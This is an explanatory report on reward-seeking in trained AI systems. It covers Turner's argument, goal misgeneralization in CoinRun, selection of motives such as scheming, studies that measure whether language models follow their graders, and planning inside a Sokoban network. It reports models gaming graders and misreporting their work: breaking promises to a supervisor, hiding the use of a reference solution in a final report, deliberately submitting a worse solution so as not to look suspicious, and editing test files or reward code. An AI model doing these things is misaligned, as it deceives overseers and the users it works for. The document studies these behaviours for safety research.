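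Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a talk that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and that the two still disagreed when they spoke afterward. One reader thought they might have talked past each other, with Bengio describing what training selects for and Turner describing what the trained policy does. Turner doubts this because he understood Bengio's claims to be about trained policies in new conditions.

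### Systems that plan, and networks that learn from reward

The writer Gwern Branwen has raised two objections to Turner's account, one of which concerns systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible moves and can recognize a won game. Gwern argues that such a program aims at reward, regardless of how its parameters were set.

Turner agrees about systems that succeed mostly through an explicit search for reward, but not about AlphaZero as a whole, which usually stops searching before the end of the game and rates the position with a trained network. By his definition, AlphaZero's play can't settle the question, because the program never has to choose between winning a game and having a win recorded. In September 2023 he added a note saying that his essay addresses *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly, without a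 model of what each action leads to.

Gwern's other objection applies even to those methods, because they can train a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and before each pull there is a 5% chance that the two probabilities swap. A network with no input can only learn a fixed preference for one lever. After a swap, it keeps pulling the same lever, which is now the worse one, until further training changes its parameters.

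A network that sees its recent payouts can do better without any change to its parameters. Say it has established that the left lever is the good one. Allowing for a swap, the probability that this is still true at the next pull is 0.95. If that pull doesn't pay, Bayes's rule gives

0.95 · 0.2 / (0.95 · 0.2 + 0.05 · 0.8) = 0.83

After another possible swap and another miss, the probability is 0.49, so the network should try the right lever. Training on payouts favors a network that switches at about this point, and such a network uses reward to decide what to do.

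This is a counterexample to any general claim that policy-gradient training can't produce a system that follows reward. It matters most for systems that can observe their reward or something close to it. A language model that writes a single answer gets no score until it has finished, but a coding agent that runs tests and reads the results is more like the network with the levers. The example doesn't show that the network would choose payouts over its task, because getting payouts is its task.

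Turner's last step concerns an agent clever enough to understand its own training. A robot that has learned to put trash away might work out that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and clean less. If it cares about clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, just as someone who cares about their family has a reason to avoid an addictive drug. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, but not more than anything else. This step assumes that the robot comes to care about clean rooms before it learns what reward is.

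### Language models know about reward before RL begins

Turner argued that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. This argument fits language models poorly because their pretraining data includes text about reward and reinforcement learning. They already have the concept of reward when RL begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyze how pretraining would affect his argument, and he withdrew the argument in December 2025.

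He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that will do anything for reward, and a model that thinks of itself as a clever AI may act that way. He also thinks a developer could probably get a model to prioritize reward just by telling it to.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which models were trained on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but gave no demonstrations. This training could increase or decrease how much a model hacked. The results suggest that a model can be inclined to exploit its grader, or not to, before it receives any reward in RL.

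Turner still holds his main claim, and he thinks that people who cite cheating by language models against it are confusing specification gaming with reward optimization. Specification gaming includes behavior such as writing the expected test answers into the code. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by changing the reward function to always return the highest possible number. Turner argues that nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely altered its reward function.

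It is often impossible to tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model values reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward, but it may also be using the phrase loosely to mean "to do well", imitating text about AI, or seeking reward as a step toward some other goal.

The distinction is sound, but the rarity of tampering is weaker evidence for Turner's view than it may seem. A model that values a high score could still pursue it by ordinary means because tampering is difficult or likely to be noticed. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. Højmark and colleagues use a broader concept, reward-seeking, which leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

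Turner has published two predictions that could prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without the task to the task without more reward over 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The preference came from standard RL, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
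- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

He also predicts that, even if someone finds such a system, RL will not have produced the preference "spontaneously". To refute this, researchers would have to find the same behavior in a model trained on no text about AI, show that the behavior persists after they remove the stereotype of the badly behaved AI, or show in some other credible way that RL alone was responsible.

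These conditions are demanding. A model that always gave the answer its grader preferred, even when it knew the answer was bad for the user, would not meet them unless it also tried to influence the signal. Both of Turner's predictions could therefore be right even if many models let their beliefs about the grader guide their work.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent that does not pursue reward may still competently pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the coin-seeking agent from the start of this report. The researcher Rohin Shah proposed the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the one it was trained on.

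In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Software generates many different levels, so the agent can't memorize a route. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place it could reach. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

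A success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

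Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some target or that it is following a fixed rule that need not have a target. They calculated the probability of several paths under each explanation in a small grid world. One policy had memorized a route and got lost when it started somewhere new, and the calculation gave a 7% chance that it was heading for a target. Another reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the chance was over 99.9%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers relied on further experiments for CoinRun.

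The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just running right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. During training, a second network, called the *critic*, had learned to predict future reward. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to those values. The agent ran past those positions, so it was not pursuing predicted reward either.

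Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A different agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent collected all of them before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. The language model in the maze described earlier similarly picked up useless keys, although its instructions named a different goal.

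More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location unless training spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

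The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward in a way its designers disliked, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on the reward used to train it. The CoinRun result is strong evidence that a trained system can competently pursue something other than its training objective. It is weaker evidence on whether agents want reward. The coin had always been at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted reward, but thought it came from reaching the end, would also have run to the right.

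### Several motives, one reward

A language model's behavior in training can fit many more motives than a CoinRun agent's. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published by Mallen and Shlegeris in December 2025, offers a way to compare them. A motive gains influence over a system to the extent that it leads to behavior that causes training and developers to keep it. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could earn the most reward:

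- *Fitness-seeking* aims at reward itself or at something closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed.
- *Scheming* aims at something that deployment makes possible, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to it.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one task and pleasing the reward model in another.

If all three produce the same behavior, reward cannot choose among them. A simplified formula shows why:

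final influence ∝ initial influence × exp(k · reward)

Here k is the amount of training. Training doesn't change the relative influence of motives that earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on how much influence each had at the start.

Training can favor a different motive over the one developers intended. Suppose 3 of 100 tests are wrong. A model acting on a motive to write correct code passes the other 97 and earns a reward of 0.97, while one acting on a motive to pass every test earns 1. Suppose also that the test-passing motive starts with one fiftieth of the other's influence. At k = 100, its relative influence has grown by a factor of about 20, so it is still weaker. At k = 200, it has grown by a factor of about 400 and is about eight times as strong as the other.

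This assumes that the system tries the behavior that would be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish RL without discovering some cheats that would have earned more reward, and that their behavior stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. Other influences on the starting point favor different outcomes. A single general goal might take fewer parameters than many specific ones, but narrow habits require less reasoning. Many possible long-term goals could also lead to scheming, which might make training more likely to produce one of them.

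Training on varied tasks also favors general motives, because an agent that thinks about what will earn reward may do well immediately on an unfamiliar task, while one with a collection of habits may have none that applies. But if a developer uses only a few kinds of grader, an agent could do well with one drive for each.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* further divides the first group. One agent might want as much reward as possible in the current training episode, while another might want to influence what the deployed system does, even if that means getting less reward now. To tell them apart, a developer could run a proposed experiment called an *honest test*, in which it truthfully offers a model control over its own reward in an isolated system. The agent that wants reward should accept, while the one that wants influence should refuse because accepting might lead the developer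 not to deploy it.

The choice is close to the one in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but the model may not believe the offer. If developers respond to a bad result by training the model until it passes, they may teach it to distrust such offers or select for a motive that is harder to detect. The test is therefore most useful to developers who don't train the model to pass it.

The behavioral selection model also leaves out parts of real training. For example, an AI system penalized early for a crude cheat might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. The definition of a motive is also broad enough to fit any behavior if we allow a separate motive for every situation, which is the triviality problem again. The account is testable only when it predicts what behavior a motive would produce in a new situation.

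### Cheating that spreads, and cheating that does not

One such prediction is that changing the instructions in training can change what a model learns from the same reward. If the instructions forbid exploiting faulty tests but the grader rewards it, a model gets more reward by disobeying. If the instructions permit it, an obedient model can get just as much. Developers call giving this permission *inoculation prompting*. It removes the incentive to disobey, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow other instructions later.

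MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that language models that learned to cheat in the company's own RL environments also became misaligned in other respects, according to a summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. A drive only to exploit faulty coding tests would not explain misalignment outside coding. But a pure reward-seeker would have no particular reason to misbehave where that earned no reward, so neither motive, in its simplest form, explains the result.

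Learning to cheat does not always lead to such wider misalignment. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a smaller model for cheating and saw almost no severe misalignment of this kind. The models and training differed too much between the studies for a comparison to show why the results differed. Their paper, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also cites Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack. This safeguard is therefore unreliable, at least when developers apply it through documents.

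Khursheed and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the reward contradicts a character the model has already learned. They trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to like certain cheeses and to prefer America, made it easy to check that the training had worked. The training used documents about the rules, example answers, and RL with a language model as the judge.

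The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form. In a separate test on such math problems, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with the trained character had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they had nearly caught up with the original model. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but they still reached 65%.

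The models gave similar answers but reasoned differently. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply. One called a shiv, an improvised knife, "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in only 34% of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem. The training did not reward or penalize the reasoning directly, but it could strengthen excuses that came before a rewarded answer. Turner's account of reward would predict this, and it doesn't require the model to want reward. However, the excuses may not have caused the answers, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives.

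In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and extra practice with questions about the constitution did not make them cheat less.

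But the character-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model on simple writing tasks with an obvious way to inflate the score, such as repeating "grateful" in a thank-you note. After the training on harmful requests, the original model also lied more often in a separate test, while the character-trained models hardly changed. These differences fit the behavioral selection model well. Training on the same reward produced much the same behavior in all the models on the tasks it covered, but their behavior elsewhere still depended on their earlier training.

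The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One constitution gave none, another said the rules applied because it assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. All the models had 20 billion parameters and could cheat on every coding task in training. Ordinary RL usually pushes less consistently against a model's character, so more of that character might survive.

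## Measuring whether language models follow the grader

A model that tries to do its task and a model that tries to please its grader will usually give the same answer, because developers build graders to reward good work. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and the grader runs the code on some examples. Both models would write the same correct code, one because the user needs it and the other because it will pass, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the code.

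More varied training helped in CoinRun but may not help here, because the grader determines the reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on every kind of task. Where the grader makes mistakes, such a model can earn more than one that does what the developers intended.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, published a way to separate the two. They change what a model believes about its grader, then check whether its behavior changes too. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The term "grader" also covers an automated judge in a test or a monitor that checks a model in use. The boat in CoastRunners doesn't count as reward-seeking under this definition, because it could earn points without representing where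 they came from. A model may be reward-seeking when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so each measurement applies only to the kind of task tested.

### Putting a belief into a model

The easiest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes treat the statement as a test. When the prompt said that a grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that this was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". In one version of the test, GPT-5.5 favored the grader over one rival authority by 19 percentage points and over another by 40. After the researchers added a line meant to make the model think about testing, it slightly disfavored the grader in both comparisons.

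They therefore put the belief into the model through further training. A language model wrote documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, set in a world where the belief is true. One, a screencast script, explains that OpenAI's graders see a certain way of building lists as a sign of expertise. The researchers then trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining, with about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens for each authority's preference. The documents describe what an authority wants but never show an AI system complying, because the model might copy such an example.

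Most of the invented preferences concern Python style and don't affect whether the code works. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, and can put text in single or double quotes. The authorities are the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. European Union law serves as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

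### Why one authority is not enough

At first, the researchers gave a model documents describing the preference of only one authority. In one test, they took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its style shifted about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from this test which one it was trying to please. A model that cares only about users could make a similar inference, because users may well like a style that graders reward.

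The solution is to make two authorities disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let p₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the first copy, and p₂ the share from the second. The measure is

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than users, and a negative gap means the reverse. A style already present in 98% of answers can gain at most two percentage points, and the logit, or log-odds, accounts for this. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. The logit is infinite when a style appears in every answer or in none, so the researchers add one imaginary answer with the style and one without it to the counts.

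### Models with known targets

To check the method on models whose targets they knew, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to act for that authority in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did. They rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own aim, then trained a copy of the model on the result.

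On short Python tasks, the method identified all three targets. The grader-pleasing model, for example, used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were swapped. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method identified the targets of the grader and leadership models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training moved it toward users on all four sets without fully reversing that preference. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in one model than at determining which authority a model follows. The planted preferences may also be shallower than those a long RL run would produce.

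### The broken promise

The main experiments used *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during training, from an RL run behind OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints may behave differently from the released o3.

In one task, a coding agent needs a file-editing tool to finish its work. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It must then either break the promise or leave the work unfinished. The researchers trained one copy of each checkpoint on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They ran each copy about 300 times and counted broken promises.

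| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the calculation is

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.2

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises when the leadership wanted the task finished.

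The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it this behavior. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it change. In one run, the model recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead because its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass. This example was hand-picked, but it shows a model considering both the leadership and the grader and choosing to follow the grader.

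Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made promises more prominent. In a second test, where an agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

### Fourteen sets of coding tasks

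Højmark and colleagues returned to coding style for a broader comparison, testing four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions. Ten of the sets involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but they scored only the code's style.

Averaged over all 14 sets, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. In each case, the estimated probability that the advantage had grown was practically 1. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was uneven. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. In the ten sets added to the original four, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader showed growth with a probability above 95%.

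One possible explanation is that the later checkpoints recall the documents more often while they work. Their reasoning does mention the documents more often, and almost every mention concerns the grader. A model might therefore write in the grader's preferred style because it recalls that preference while coding, without weighing it against what users want. This would still be reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, but it would be a weaker finding than a model knowingly putting its grader's preferences above those of users.

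The researchers tried to rule this explanation out by keeping only the runs in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still grew. But the filter removed nearly all of the earliest checkpoint's runs on the ten added sets and left only seven or eight of the 14 sets usable for each comparison with the grader. Differences in recall probably explain part of the growth, but too little data remained to estimate how much.

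In the prompt-based tests, both the early and late checkpoints also favored the grader, but there was no consistent increase between them. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's tendency to reason about tests distorted the result, and they note that this checkpoint had also become generally worse at following instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but they trusted the document method over the prompt method partly because it showed the increase they expected. All the o3 evidence also comes from a single training run. The trend would be much more convincing if a second run, from another developer, showed the same increase.

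The documents could also bias the results. Stories about graders who care about quotation marks may be easier to believe than stories about executives who do. The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, but could not exclude every difference. A fixed bias would affect all the checkpoints, so the evidence that the gap grew is stronger than the evidence for its size at any one checkpoint. A later model might also find stories about graders more believable than an earlier one would. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one rated all four authorities' documents slightly lower.

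### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models with RL on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them. A more general drive to satisfy the grader would give a model a reason to take into account whether the grader favors loops, but a narrow drive to edit test files would not.

Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used comprehensions on short Python tasks when the grader preferred them. Averaged over the three rival authorities, the difference rose from 33 percentage points before the training in cheating to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models were not just repeating the trick they had learned.

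These figures cover one style on one set of tasks. The grader's advantage also grew on most of the other tasks and styles, but for Kimi K2.5 it was small or negative on the task with the promise, and the margins of error there were wide. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned more openly about reward, which fits its larger increase. The result supports the idea that rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model more responsive to its grader in general, at least when it writes code.

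### Reasoning about graders, stated and unstated

Some models write openly that they are trying to satisfy a grader. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, while a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint followed the grader. On tests designed to elicit this behavior, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs, and their final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Another language model assigned these labels. If they are roughly right, anyone who relied on the written reasoning would miss some of the behavior.

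A model that thinks about its grader doesn't always seek the highest score. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case in which the model hid its access to the correct answers. Højmark and colleagues recount that it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was therefore responding to a possible inspection as well as to the score.

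Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also describes a search for thoughts about graders that the model did not write down. The search covered tens of thousands of episodes from the model's RL training. Researchers recorded the network's internal activity at 50 random points in each episode. A second network translated each recording into a short description in ordinary language, and a Claude model judged whether the description concerned a grader or a scoring rubric.

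In about 5% of episodes, the check found signs that the model was aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to adapt its behavior to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% may be too low, because the researchers sampled only a small part of each episode. Awareness of a grader is much weaker evidence that a model follows the grader than a change in behavior is. Anthropic judged that reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behavior.

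Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, gives an example where awareness of the grader seems to matter more. A coding agent was working in a project whose version history contained the reference solution, and the task did not forbid looking at it. The model used the solution, described its choice as ordinary good engineering, and did not mention the source in its final report. The translation of its internal activity described reasoning that had to look like good practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". But Anthropic warns that these translations can be wrong, and that even a correct one shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it acts on the idea.

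Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this work, probes showed that Fable 5 represents coding tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grows during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation helps it earn reward. However, suppression can also damage a model's work in general. In a different experiment, on Opus 4.8, output got worse even when Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions unrelated to testing. Anthropic also found less awareness of graders in Mythos 5 in deployment settings, as one would expect if the model has learned to think about graders mainly where it encounters them.

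### Tampering with the reward

In all these examples, the models respond to the grader, but almost none of them try to change the reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which Turner cites, tested whether a model would. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of specification gaming, starting with flattery. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which they had never rewarded it for doing.

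The model edited the code in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Those cases show that a habit of gaming tasks can spread to tampering. The low rate doesn't rule out that the model values reward but avoids tampering. The model is also more than two years old and less capable than current ones.

No system described here meets all of Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer. The late o3 checkpoint comes closest to meeting the first, which is that the system prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it avoided breaking its promise in 91% of runs, although this usually meant leaving the task unfinished. That is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but he requires the preference to hold across varied tasks. The documents may also have encouraged honesty directly, as they seem to have done with the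 early checkpoint.

His second condition is that the preference came from standard RL. The growth between checkpoints fits this, and nobody instructed the model to maximize reward. But o3's pretraining text probably included a lot about AI systems that chase reward, so the results can't show that RL alone was responsible, which his further prediction requires. The checkpoint clearly fails the third condition, because keeping a promise to please a grader is not an attempt to influence the reward signal. Denison's model did tamper, but very rarely, and only after training designed to encourage gaming.

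The method of Højmark and colleagues also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to another goal, because both would get the same score. The two models would behave differently if the grader could no longer affect their future, since the second would then have no reason to seek its approval.

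## Search and planning inside trained networks

Researchers can rarely tell from behavior alone how a system reaches its choices, as the table of stored chess moves showed. A model that does what its grader rewards might compare possible actions before choosing one, or it might produce a learned response without comparing any. To find out whether a trained network searches, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

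### Why training might produce an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a *learned optimizer*. They call it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the training process. Its internal objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, and nobody chooses it.

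Their main reason to expect learned optimizers is that some tasks are too varied for fixed habits. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Building a network that can supply x bits for itself in any situation costs f(x), and training spreads what is left over the N situations:

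bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and building a network that can supply 10 bits by searching uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 100 bits for each kind, while the searching network gets 50 bits from the remaining 500 and 10 from search, or 60 in total. With 100 kinds, habits alone provide 10 bits and the searching network gets 5 + 10 = 15. The searching network gets more bits than habits alone once there are more than 50 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

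Search can also be compact, and training tends to favor simpler solutions. For example, a general method for getting through any maze takes less space to write down than directions through one long maze. If a network can store intermediate results, it can spread a long search over several steps.

Other considerations make search less likely to develop. Some tasks don't require it, since a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Search takes time whenever the network runs, so a penalty on running time favors fixed rules. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and it may never arrive at a search procedure if half of one is useless. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

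### A network that plans in Sokoban

The best-understood candidate for learned planning is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network wasn't programmed to plan, and learned by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

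Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network chooses its moves. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid out like the level, and it carries their values over from one move to the next. Many channels stand for a direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that when a box is on that square, the network will push it right. If a box has to go two squares down and then two right, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. The researchers call the 59 channels that store routes *path channels*.

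The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes and the targets, which creates short pieces of path.
2. It extends these pieces a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It extends straight paths more strongly than turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from running through a wall. The negative values can also spread back along a path that has hit a dead end and erase it, so that another route can grow.
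4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.
5. Other channels read the agent's next move from the surviving path.

On one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight past a turn and hit a wall. The negative values at the wall erased the path's last stretch, and the path then took the turn and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made these values positive, nothing erased the bad path, and the network planned a route through the wall. They found path channels and the same kind of path extension in four other networks they trained separately.

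The researchers also tested whether the network depends on its stored routes. They wiped the values that the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves, so the network had to rebuild them from what it could currently see. This cut the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the stored movements of the boxes and the agent, and could make the agent take a different action in 88.1% of cases. The network therefore uses these routes to decide what to do.

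Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about another network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes, each with only 160 parameters, to predict from the network's activity at a single square which way the agent would later move onto that square or push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the answer. Changing the plans also changed the agent's behavior.

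### Time to think

If a network plans, extra time should help it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this in an earlier study of their Sokoban network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They froze the game at the start of each level and let the network process the same picture six times before it could move. Its success rate rose by 4.7%, and its stored plan grew longer and predicted its later moves better. In levels that the network could solve only with this pause, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without it.

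The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, when pushing a box too soon does the most damage. The six-step pause removed about three quarters of these early circles. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles and by 1.37 during other steps. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circling steps with waiting.

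So training produced an agent that gives up a little reward now for a better chance of 10 points later. We would expect this of a system that pursues total reward in the as-if sense. But the network may not calculate the total, because training could have taught it to circle whenever its plan is incomplete.

### What the Sokoban network optimizes

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the network is a learned optimizer. It generates possible paths, discards those that fail and acts on the one that survives, which fits the first half of the definition well. The second half requires the network to compare the options using an internal objective. The researchers suggest that the strength of a path serves as this objective, since targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them.

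If so, the internal objective differs from the training objective. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the strength of a path includes no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects first. The researchers tested this by giving it two partly built paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one. On ordinary levels, taking the route that connects first works nearly as well as taking the shortest route, so training put little pressure on the network to change. This is the same kind of mismatch as the coin-seeking agent's preference for running right, though it does much less harm.

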